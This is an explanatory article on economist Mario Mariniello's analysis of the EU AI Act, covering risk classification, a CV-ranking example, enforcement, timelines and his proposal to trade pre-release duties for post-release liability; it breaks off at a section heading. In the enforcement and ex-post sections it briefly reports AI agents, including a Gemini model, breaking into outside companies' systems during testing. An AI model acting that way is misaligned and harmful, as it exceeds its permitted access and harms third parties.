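# Mario Mariniello on the EU AI Act: classifying risk, setting obligations and enforcing them

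## Who Mariniello is and how the AI Act works

Mario Mariniello is an economist at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank that works on European economic policy. He studies how governments regulate digital markets, and since 2025 he has written repeatedly about the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for companies and public bodies according to the risk an AI system poses, and many of the heaviest duties must be met before a system reaches the market. In June 2026 Mariniello proposed lighter duties before release (ex-ante rules) in exchange for stronger monitoring, court review and liability once a system is in use (ex-post rules).

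### A competition economist

Mariniello came to AI through competition policy. He holds a doctorate in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, and from 2007 to 2012 he worked on the Chief Economist Team in the European Commission's competition department. According to an older version of Bruegel's *Mario Mariniello*, he analyzed the economics of antitrust and merger cases in technology and transport there. That background may explain some of his preference for ex-post enforcement, since antitrust cases (unlike merger reviews) usually start from something a firm has already done.

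He later advised on digital policy at the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank under President Jean-Claude Juncker, and then led Bruegel's project on the future of work and inclusive growth. He has also worked on AI in workplaces at the Commission's employment department, according to his College of Europe faculty page, *Mario Mariniello*. Oxford University Press published his book *Digital Economic Policy* in 2022. He returned to Bruegel as a non-resident fellow in September 2024, according to the author's note to his *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU’s Digital Markets Act*. He is now a senior fellow there.

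Little of his writing on the Act appears to date from 2021 to 2024, the years in which the EU institutions negotiated it. The main piece is a paper on biometric technologies at work. Bruegel's own analysis of the nearly final text, in March 2024, came from his colleague Bertin Martens. Most of Mariniello's commentary therefore concerns a finished law, which the institutions were already revising as he wrote. The principal items, with dates mostly from Bruegel's current profile of him, are these:

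- November 2021: Hoffmann and Mariniello's *Biometric technologies at work*, a proposal for classifying workplace uses.
- June 2025: Mariniello's *Efficiency and Distributive Goals in the EU Tech Regulatory Strategy*, in the journal *Intereconomics*.
- September 2025: *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority*, on who should enforce the EU's digital laws.
- Autumn 2025: *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth*, on the first plans to loosen the Act.
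- March 2026: *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a longer treatment of the enforcement proposal.
- March 2026: *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets*, a reply to the economic case for loosening.
- June 2026: *The right balance*, his main policy brief on reforming the Act.
- September 2026: *Europe still needs to do more to provide real artificial intelligence reassurance*, on harm that appears after deployment.
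- November 2026: *Europe should lead on a global AI incident reporting compact*, on sharing information about AI failures.

### A product-safety law with four tiers

The Act takes its procedures from EU law on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, assembles a file of evidence, adds the CE mark and may then sell throughout the single market. Inspectors can intervene afterwards.

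Under the Act, the *provider* is the company or person that develops an AI system and places it on the EU market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer. Mariniello often calls the deployer the "user". Most classification depends on the *intended purpose*, the use the provider says the system is meant for.

This system fits AI imperfectly. A testing house can measure whether a lift's brakes hold, but whether software treats job applicants fairly depends partly on who uses it, on whom, and what they do with the result. Martens (2024) pointed out in *The European Union AI Act* that people can adapt models such as those behind ChatGPT to an almost unlimited range of purposes, so nobody can assess every risk in advance. He wrote that the legislators tried to get around this with a general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights. He also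 reported that one of the Act's co-architects in the European Parliament considered the mix of product safety and fundamental rights ill-suited to AI models.

The top tier covers uses that the Act bans. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, added in 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

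High-risk systems form the second tier and must meet set requirements before companies can sell them. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside check, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas, which includes employment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control.

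The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties only. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act imposes very few obligations on them.

General-purpose AI models fall outside the tiers and have their own rules. These models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Their developers must give documentation to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", for example to public security or democratic processes. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a model enters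 this group when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it, and that its developer must then evaluate it and assess its risks. The Act presumes that a model has reached that level once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

### One hiring tool, from classification to use

For example, a company that sells software for reading CVs and ranking applicants is the provider, so it first has to classify the software by risk. Recruitment is in Annex III, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

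A provider can avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its system, although in a listed area, poses no significant risk of harm. This might be true of a program that only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must document that assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as a program that ranks candidates by their likely performance. If the company added a module that infers candidates' emotions from video interviews, it would violate the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces.

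Before selling the ranking tool, the provider has to:

- run a risk-management process and a quality management system;
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and look for biases likely to lead to discrimination;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give deployers usable instructions and design the tool so that a person can oversee it;
- reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

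Checking for bias can require data the company would not normally be allowed to use, such as applicants' ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, keeps an exception for this under strict conditions. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, must not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment extends the exception to deployers, so an employer could run its own check, though that article does not require it to.

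The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool is a self-assessment. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside inspector. The company can therefore sign its declaration, affix the CE mark and register the tool without an independent body having examined it. If the provider follows a recognised EU standard, it is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself what terms like "appropriate" accuracy mean for a CV ranker.

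An employer that buys the tool has duties too. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, make sure the data it feeds in are relevant, keep the logs for at least six months, and report serious problems. It must tell candidates that it is using the system on them. Before using a high-risk system on existing staff, it must inform them and their representatives. A public employer must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, though an ordinary private employer need not. The provider must keep monitoring the tool after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

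An employer can also become a provider. Instead of buying the specialist product, it might configure a general office chatbot to rank applicants. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the pre-sale duties. Under the amended law, the chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably write that into their terms, which would leave the employer with a provider's obligations but little of the information needed to meet them.

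### Who enforces what

Each member state must name at least one *notifying authority* and at least one *market surveillance authority*. The notifying authority approves the private inspection bodies that assess certain systems before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate a system, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, it is €35 million or 7%. Smaller firms face the lower of the two amounts.

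National governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and no national authority shares that task. The 2026 amendments also give it exclusive charge of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model or by another firm in the same corporate group. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including products under EU safety law, law enforcement, financial institutions and the administration of justice, but employment is not one of them.

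Who supervises the CV ranker depends on who made the underlying model. If a specialist firm builds the tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises only the model. If OpenAI sold a ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the tool's provider, while the national authority would still supervise the employer using it. A rejected candidate who suspects a breach can complain in either case, but may find it hard to know where.

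In October 2026, weeks after the Commission gained its new powers, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The question is difficult because the Act is modelled on product safety law, where most duties are tied to placing a product on the market.

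### When the rules apply

The Act's general date of application was originally 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The amending law postponed the high-risk dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind*. The timetable is now as follows.

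| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; a general duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
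| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

World Commerce Review describes the delays as sixteen months for Annex III uses and twenty-four months for products. The second figure counts from August 2026, but the 2024 Act had set August 2027 as the date for products, so their delay is twelve months.

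The high-risk duties described above are still a year away for the hiring tool, and some tools will escape them for longer. Under the text that Parliament and Council adopted, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a CV ranker sold to private employers has no such deadline. The effect of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change, because providers update and retrain their software all the time.

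## Deciding which uses of AI are risky

In November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Mariniello and Mia Hoffmann, then a research assistant at Bruegel, published a paper on biometric technologies at work. The proposal already listed AI for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk. Hoffmann and Mariniello agreed that such uses could be very risky, but objected that the text didn't explain where the risk came from or how it turned into harm, so a regulator couldn't tell harmful uses from helpful ones. Companies also couldn't tell from the text what would count as a "foreseeable" risk. To fill this gap, the two sorted the technologies by what employers do with them.

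### The 2021 taxonomy

The paper defines biometrics more broadly than the usual sense of recognising people by their bodies or behaviour, as a fingerprint lock does. Its definition covers AI technologies that use a person's biometric data to infer things about them, including their mood, concentration, health or personality. The data may be physical (fingerprints, the shape of a face), physiological (heart rate, muscle use) or behavioural (gait, typing rhythm, pitch of voice). Software extracts features that its designers take as indicators, such as breathing rhythm for stress, and a model turns them into a classification.

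The paper then divides workplace systems into four groups by purpose, and assigns benefits and risks to each:

| Purpose | Workers may gain | Workers may suffer | Employers may gain | Employers risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No passwords or keycards to lose | Loss of privacy, surveillance, function creep | Better security, less insider fraud | Data protection liability |
| Recruitment | A more objective interview | Discrimination, spurious correlations, no feedback | Lower costs, perhaps fairer hiring | Liability, lost talent |
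| Monitoring | An objective record of their effort | Surveillance, loss of autonomy, mistrust, worse jobs | Higher productivity, less time theft | Higher staff turnover |
| Safety and wellbeing | Fewer accidents and illnesses | Surveillance, exposure of intimate health data, function creep | Lower costs from incidents | Data protection liability |

"Function creep" means using data for a purpose that the worker never agreed to. A system that verifies identity from typing rhythm, for instance, can lead to this because it also captures what the person types. About one in ten EU companies used biometric authentication in 2019. Workers don't have to remember a fingerprint, but they can't replace it after a data breach.

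Vendors of recruitment tools look for correlations between existing employees' test results and their job performance, then rank applicants by how they compare. Unilever claimed that its tool had increased diversity among new staff and saved 100,000 hours of interviews a year. But the paper cites a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that facial expressions of emotion depend heavily on context, so inferences that ignore context may have no validity. Another study cited in the paper found that a system assigned more negative feelings to black faces.

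Hoffmann and Mariniello saw the most promise in workplace safety. About 3,300 workers in the EU died in accidents in 2018. One prototype they describe keeps a machine switched off until the worker puts on the right protective gear. But an employer could also use safety data to judge workers' performance.

They concluded that no biometric technology is inherently good or bad for workers, and that removing bias is necessary but not sufficient. Unbiased monitoring may make assessments fairer and still leave people more stressed. This is the paper's most useful point for the AI Act, because a provider can test for bias before sale but not for how a particular manager will use the results.

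### What the evidence can support

The paper is mostly a review of academic studies, vendors' descriptions and press reports. The authors acknowledge that its figures on adoption are limited. A Commission survey found that 42% of EU firms used some kind of AI and 3% used sentiment analysis. But only about 5% of the firms approached had replied, and the survey didn't distinguish between AI used on staff and AI used on customers.

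The paper compares robot adoption with workplace accidents, assuming that highly automated sectors also use more biometric equipment. Robot adoption grew mostly after 2013, while injuries fell mainly before then. From this, the paper cautiously infers that safety had not yet driven much investment in technology. The test is weak because robot adoption is a poor proxy for the use of fatigue sensors, and many other things affect injury rates.

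The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A taxonomy can show what kinds of harm to look for, but not how likely they are. The table doesn't show whether monitoring harms one worker in ten or one in a thousand, or whether interview software discriminates more than the human interviewers it replaces. The paper cites one experiment comparing software with recruiters, in which an algorithm picked candidates who were more likely to pass interviews and more productive once hired. But that algorithm evaluated CVs rather than faces or voices.

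The lack of data shaped the recommendations. Hoffmann and Mariniello wanted:

- more detail in the law on how employers use each technology;
- statistics collected directly from employers, since the planned EU database would rely on providers, who can't foresee every risk that arises in a workplace;
- assessments by larger employers before they adopt high-risk systems, possibly with their workers taking part, followed by staff surveys afterwards;
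- a definition of biometric data that did not depend on identifying individuals;
- incentives, possibly through tax, that would reward safety technology and, if anything, penalise intensive monitoring and automated emotional scrutiny.

### A driver's camera and a call centre

The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are often blurred. Amazon, for example, installed AI cameras in its delivery vans to film drivers continuously and warn them about speeding, fatigue or distraction. The paper classes these cameras as safety tools, but it also mentions reports that they penalised drivers unfairly and reduced their earnings. Cameras that affect pay are also monitoring tools, with the harms the paper attributes to monitoring.

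The adopted Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the first step is to establish what the camera infers. Tiredness counts as a physical state, so systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers are not banned, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Distraction is harder to classify. A 2025 legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, treats attentiveness, focus and boredom as relevant states of mind. A camera that registers a driver looking away from the road probably only detects a movement. If it classifies him as bored, it is probably inferring an emotion.

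The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission interprets them narrowly in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify. Measuring a driver's stress to prevent crashes might qualify if no less intrusive method would work.

A camera that is exempt from the ban can still be high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, so the stress-detecting camera would be high-risk even with a valid safety reason. Annex III also covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. An alarm that wakes a drowsy driver and stores nothing would probably fall under neither entry. If the vendor adds a dashboard that ranks drivers for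 their managers, the employment entry applies.

The vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by leaving the final decision to a manager. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include a long chapter on employment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* summarises the chapter's test as whether the system materially influences decisions about workers. The guidelines won't be binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for national authorities.

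The Act can treat parts of the same product differently. Hoffmann and Mariniello describe call-centre software by Cogito, a US company, which they class as monitoring. It analysed the voices of both customer and agent for more than 200 signs of emotion, told agents to slow down or show more empathy, and alerted supervisors to calls that were going badly. The Act now bans the part that infers agents' emotions. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a nearly identical example of call centres using voice recognition to track employees' anger.

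The part that analyses customers remains legal, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, though it would count as high-risk emotion recognition. If supervisors were meant to rate agents by how angry their customers sounded, the employment entry would also apply. Software that infers emotions from written chats falls outside the ban because text is not biometric data. Hogan Lovells points out that, under the draft guidelines, calling an angry emotion an "angry attitude" doesn't exempt a system.

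The workplace ban on emotion recognition goes further than Hoffmann and Mariniello did. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but Parliament included it in its 2023 amendments. The Act's preamble justifies it partly by the technology's limited reliability, a concern the paper also raised about interview software.

On employers' duties, the Act falls short of what the paper wanted. A private employer has to inform its staff, but not to ask their opinion, assess the effects on their work or survey them later. The Act's impact assessments fall mainly on public bodies, while the paper had larger companies in mind. (EU data protection law fills part of this gap, since it often requires an impact assessment for systematic monitoring and, where appropriate, the views of the people monitored.)

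The authors also did not get the data they wanted from employers. Private employers do not have to register the high-risk systems they use, so the EU database still depends mostly on providers. In March 2026 Mariniello criticised a plan to stop registering systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The European Parliament and Council kept that registration in the final amendment but shortened the form. The authors did get most of what they wanted on the definition of biometric data, which no longer requires that the data identify someone. The definition still covers only personal data, so it may not include the aggregate data that they feared employers could use to control a workforce collectively.

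### Harmful uses outside the intended purpose

Hoffmann and Mariniello classified systems by how employers use them, whereas the Act relies mostly on the provider's intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, that purpose alone determines whether a system falls under Annex III. The European Commission specifies that the provider must settle this before sale, whether or not anyone ever uses the system for that purpose.

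Mariniello objected in a March 2026 article for Bruegel that this leaves a gap for unexpected uses that prove harmful. His examples were "nudification" algorithms, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, and agentic AI, whose effects he said were still unclear. The objection takes up one short paragraph of an article that mainly argues against loosening the Act.

The draft guidelines narrow the gap somewhat. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. But this only helps with uses already listed in Annex III, which did not include nudification.

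Nudification is an imperfect example of Mariniello's point. If an app is sold for undressing people in photographs, its provider's description of the intended purpose would have revealed the problem, but the Act had no ban or high-risk entry covering it. The harm was also foreseeable, since such apps were already circulating in 2019. His argument better fits general tools such as Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Earlier in 2026, Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

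The ninth prohibition, which the June 2026 amendments added, covers both kinds of tool and now applies, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. For intimate images, it is limited to realistic depictions of an identifiable person made without explicit consent. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

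- generating prohibited material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and could include training a model to refuse such requests or filtering its output. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

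The amendment closes the gap for this one harm by dropping the reliance on intended purpose that Mariniello had criticised. It doesn't change the method for the rest of the Act. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add high-risk uses itself, but only within the eight areas already listed. Adding a new area or a new ban requires another law. Legislators dealt with nudification tools quickly partly because they were already negotiating a bill to amend the Act when the Grok scandal broke.

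His other example remains largely unresolved. The draft guidelines treat a group of linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. But an agent sold for general office work stays outside the high-risk tier whatever it ends up doing, as long as its provider has properly excluded high-risk uses. This matters for incidents like the hacking cases the EU is investigating, because no provider would list hacking third parties as an intended purpose.

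### Two other critics of the categories

Two years earlier, Martens had identified much the same weakness when he pointed out that some models have almost unlimited uses. He also argued that risks move between developers, deployers and users as companies connect models to other software, so assessing one model in isolation will miss some of them. His argument agrees with Mariniello's objection and with the 2021 paper's claim that harm depends on the workplace. Martens was more concerned that an incomplete law would leave companies facing legal uncertainty and high costs, and he left open whether it would smother innovation. Mariniello thinks regulation has had little to do with Europe's weak performance in AI, and wants the gaps filled without weakening the law.

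The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues more broadly that the Act's categories came out of political bargaining and rest on little evidence of how often or how badly particular systems cause harm. Because Annex III is a fixed list, it can include harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, and leave providers to prove that these tools deserve an exemption. It can also miss risky ones, such as some health applications that don't legally count as medical devices. Ebers wants the Commission to use its powers to revise the list based on evidence, and to weigh a system's benefits against its risks as a separate step.

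Mariniello's March 2026 objection covers only half of this, the harmful uses that the Act misses. The 2021 paper is closer to Ebers, since it lists both benefits and harms for every use and warns against rules that would discourage employers from buying safety technology. But Ebers's demand for evidence also counts against the taxonomy, which has no figures on how often harm occurs. Revising Annex III as Ebers proposes would require the kind of workplace data that Hoffmann and Mariniello found missing in 2021, and the Act still doesn't require private employers to supply it.

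## Deciding what to require before and after release

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the AI Act as part of a package meant to reduce the burden of the EU's digital rules. The next day, Bruegel published Mariniello's method for judging such cuts in *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025). He objected that the Commission had cited urgency to justify publishing no impact assessment, and that it had presented the package as having no downside for anyone.

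### Efficiency and distribution

The framework treats regulation as a way of producing two public goods. One is competitiveness, which Mariniello measures by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The other is "digital fairness", which covers privacy, online safety, cybersecurity, consumer protection and ethical standards for AI. A change in the rules has an *efficiency effect* if it raises the sum of the two, and a *distributive effect* if it lowers one of them. Many changes have both effects, because they raise one good by more than they lower the other.

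An economy can only produce so much growth and protection together. If it falls short of that limit, for example because companies have to report the same facts to two authorities, better rules can increase both. At the limit, more of one means less of the other. Mariniello objects that the Commission describes nearly all its proposals as improving both. He looked at the impact assessments for 14 major digital initiatives since 2019, and none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. In its 2025 package, the Commission conversely promised that cutting rules would leave protection intact.

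Mariniello divides distributive effects into two kinds. *Mitigating* effects shift value between groups but leave business models largely unchanged. The Digital Markets Act, for instance, stops large platforms from favouring their own services, which moves revenue to their rivals. *Steering* effects push companies towards a different kind of technology. One study he cites found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, steered start-ups in data-heavy sectors towards privacy-preserving software.

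The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties illustrates the framework. It is more efficient for a company selling a CV-ranking tool, which avoids building a compliance process before the technical standards exist and then rebuilding it. The mitigating effect is that job applicants bear the risk of undetected bias for another sixteen months, while the provider keeps the money it would have spent on testing. The delay probably also has a steering effect, because tools already on sale at the deadline escape the duties until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to release early and then change little. The Commission justified the delay by pointing to the missing standards, which is an argument only about efficiency.

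Mariniello also uses the framework to separate badly designed duties from those that are deliberately costly. He cites an online retail experiment in which removing gender bias from prediction models raised costs by 8% to 10%, an increase he attributes to a political choice. He is less convinced by the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, because developers already compete on accuracy. This argument is weak for hiring tools, because the employer who picks the tool seldom finds out about the good candidates it rejected, and the candidates have no say in the purchase.

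The framework is better at identifying trade-offs than at resolving them. Adding productivity to fairness requires a common unit, which the paper doesn't supply. Mariniello suggests measures such as the ratio of safety-oriented to monitoring-oriented AI applications in workplaces, but two people could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the delay was worth it.

### The gap with the United States

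In a March 2026 article for Bruegel, Mariniello attributes Europe's technology gap to older industrial choices, above all its concentration on mid-tech sectors such as cars. He was answering the political case for loosening the AI Act, which holds that regulation is partly to blame for the gap. The gap predates these rules. In 2003 the EU accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research and development, and the United States for 55%. By 2013 the shares were 18% and 53%. The GDPR has applied only since 2018, and most of the AI Act's duties were not yet in force when he wrote.

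Money is another part of his explanation. Between 2013 and 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. His main counterexample is China. He cites an estimate that its best models were only two months behind the American ones, although Chinese companies must train chatbots on government-approved information, obey strict content rules and keep up with frequent new decrees. Industrial electricity also cost more than twice as much in the EU as in China in 2024.

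These figures show that the digital rules didn't start the gap, but they don't measure what the rules have added to it. The research figures stop five years before the GDPR applied. The investment totals end in 2024, before the AI Act's first duties took effect, so they could reflect at most investors' expectations about the law. The Chinese example shows that a country can have both strict rules and a strong AI industry, but nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with lighter rules. A proper test would compare companies or products covered by a given rule with similar ones that aren't.

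There is some evidence that rules have economic drawbacks, including in Mariniello's own November 2025 paper. It cites estimates that complying with the GDPR costs smaller firms up to €500,000 a year, and a study that found web technology markets had become more concentrated since the law was introduced. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) adds that technology companies appear to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe partly because of the Act. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), still agrees with Mariniello that other factors matter much more for European growth.

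Mariniello is probably right about the overall gap, since compliance costs can hardly explain why American AI companies attracted more than nine times as much investment. But we can't infer much from this about the effect of any single duty. A few hundred thousand euros in compliance costs could stop a small company from launching a hiring tool, even if it won't determine whether Europe produces a rival to OpenAI.

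Mariniello's argument for keeping protections also has a weak point. He suggests that reducing protections could undermine trust and lower demand for digital services, but concedes that demand for AI will probably grow whatever regulators do. If so, protections have to be worth having for their own sake, which is closer to the position in his framework.

### What became law

The Commission's package contained two bills. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act, while a parallel bill would amend data protection law. Mariniello's March article discusses them as a single plan, but most of what he criticised was in the second bill and would not change the AI Act.

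| Change he criticised | Which bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No more registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | AI | Legislators kept registration, with a shorter form |
| Easier use of sensitive data by AI companies | Both | The AI law allows it for detecting and correcting bias; it doesn't open up training in general |
| More situations in which fully automated decisions are legal, including dismissals | Data protection | Not in the AI law |
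| A narrower definition of personal data, which could exclude some data with names replaced by codes | Data protection | Not in the AI law |

The regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted amends the AI Act and two product-safety laws, on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. The agenda behind the other bill is still active, though. Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore*, counted the GDPR among the targets of Brussels' deregulation drive in October.

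Of the changes in the table, only the one on sensitive data became law, and in a form that mostly avoids his objection. He feared that algorithms would use people's religion or sexual orientation against them, but the new provision only widens the existing exception for checking and correcting bias. However, the exception now applies well beyond high-risk systems, and any new collection of sensitive data can leak.

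The adopted law also loosens the Act in ways that his March article doesn't discuss:

- Companies used to have to *ensure* that staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding.
- Fewer systems count as safety components. If the provider intends a system only for convenience, user assistance or better performance, it no longer qualifies.
- The Commission can switch off particular AI Act duties for a product where other EU product law protects people equally well.
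- Some concessions for small companies now extend to slightly larger ones.

The law also takes AI in machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. They give the example of a forklift whose AI-assisted emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record.

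Moving machinery to its own rules may not hurt workers. The high-risk duties for products were not due to start before August 2028, so if the Commission delivers equivalent safeguards on time, manufacturers get one rulebook and workers keep their protection. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* recommends a more sectoral approach of this kind. In Mariniello's terms, the change could be an efficiency gain or a transfer from workers to manufacturers, depending on the safeguards the Commission has yet to write.

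### The exchange proposed in 2026

Mariniello published his alternative, *The right balance*, on 11 June 2026, five days before Parliament approved the amendments. Bruegel summarises it as a proposal to lighten duties before release in exchange for stronger monitoring, judicial review and liability afterwards, with the aim of curbing harm without stifling markets.

For the CV-ranking tool, such a trade might mean less documentation before sale. In exchange, the authorities would monitor how the tool ranks real applicants, courts would have a larger role in checking decisions, and people harmed by the tool would have a realistic claim for compensation. His earlier writing suggests that he might relax the accuracy requirement.

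There is a good economic argument for a shift of this kind. Once a tool is in use, an authority can see what managers do with it, which a provider can't test before sale. Paperwork costs much the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand, so it burdens small companies most, whereas liability costs rise with the harm a product does.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* mostly provides the first half of this trade by delaying and trimming duties before sale. It also adds the ban on nudification tools and gives the AI Office more power over some systems, but it creates no general right to compensation. The order matters politically because a company that wants lighter duties before sale has a reason to accept stronger liability in return, and loses much of that reason once it has them.

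Mariniello returned to the question of what to require after release on 16 September 2026, in *Europe still needs to do more to provide real artificial intelligence reassurance*. According to Bruegel's summary, he argues that the EU's rules focus on assessing risk before a product reaches the market, and that harm after deployment also calls for more supervision and liability.

A case that emerged two days later is hard to fit into any division between "before" and "after". Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. The intrusion happened while the developer was still testing, so monitoring that begins when a product goes on sale would have missed it. To cover AI agents, Mariniello's exchange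 would have to count testing as use whenever a model can reach the outside world.

Agents also make it harder to decide who should carry the duties. CERRE (2025) argues that agentic AI fits neither of the Act's main categories and that much of its risk depends on how people deploy it. It suggests that one company, such as the system's provider, can take the main responsibility before sale, which avoids duplicated work, but that everyone in the chain should cooperate and share information afterwards. This is compatible with Mariniello's proposal and would keep the duties after release from falling on the provider alone.

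### Applying the rules gently, or letting them change

A year before Mariniello's brief, Meyers proposed lightening the burden without rebalancing the law. The Act already leaves room for judgement. Providers of high-risk systems have to deal only with risks that they can reasonably reduce or eliminate, and the remaining risk has to be "acceptable", but not zero. Companies also help to write the technical standards. If authorities apply these rules proportionately, he argues, the Act can protect people without keeping new firms out of the market.

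But he also thinks that the real burden will come from the Act's substantive demands, which nobody was then proposing to change, and that trimming reports will achieve less. Mariniello's exchange deserves serious attention because it could affect those demands. However, Meyers also wants investors to know in advance what the law requires, and liability makes that harder because a court decides after the event what a careful provider should have done. A small company might prefer to follow a checklist, even a tedious one, than risk a lawsuit whose outcome is uncertain.

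The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel wants the law to include ways for its rules to change as the technology does. The Act already allows some of this by letting the Commission update the list of high-risk uses, though that power did not help against nudification tools. An adaptive law would need a steady supply of evidence on what goes wrong, which the stronger ex-post monitoring Mariniello wants could provide.

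Meyers's worry applies here too. He describes investors who finance a product believing it is low-risk and then see the Commission reclassify it. He therefore thinks the authorities should use such powers sparingly for now. One compromise would be to specify in advance what kind of evidence triggers a change, such as a certain number of serious incidents of the same type, so that companies could anticipate new duties.

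### What liability can do

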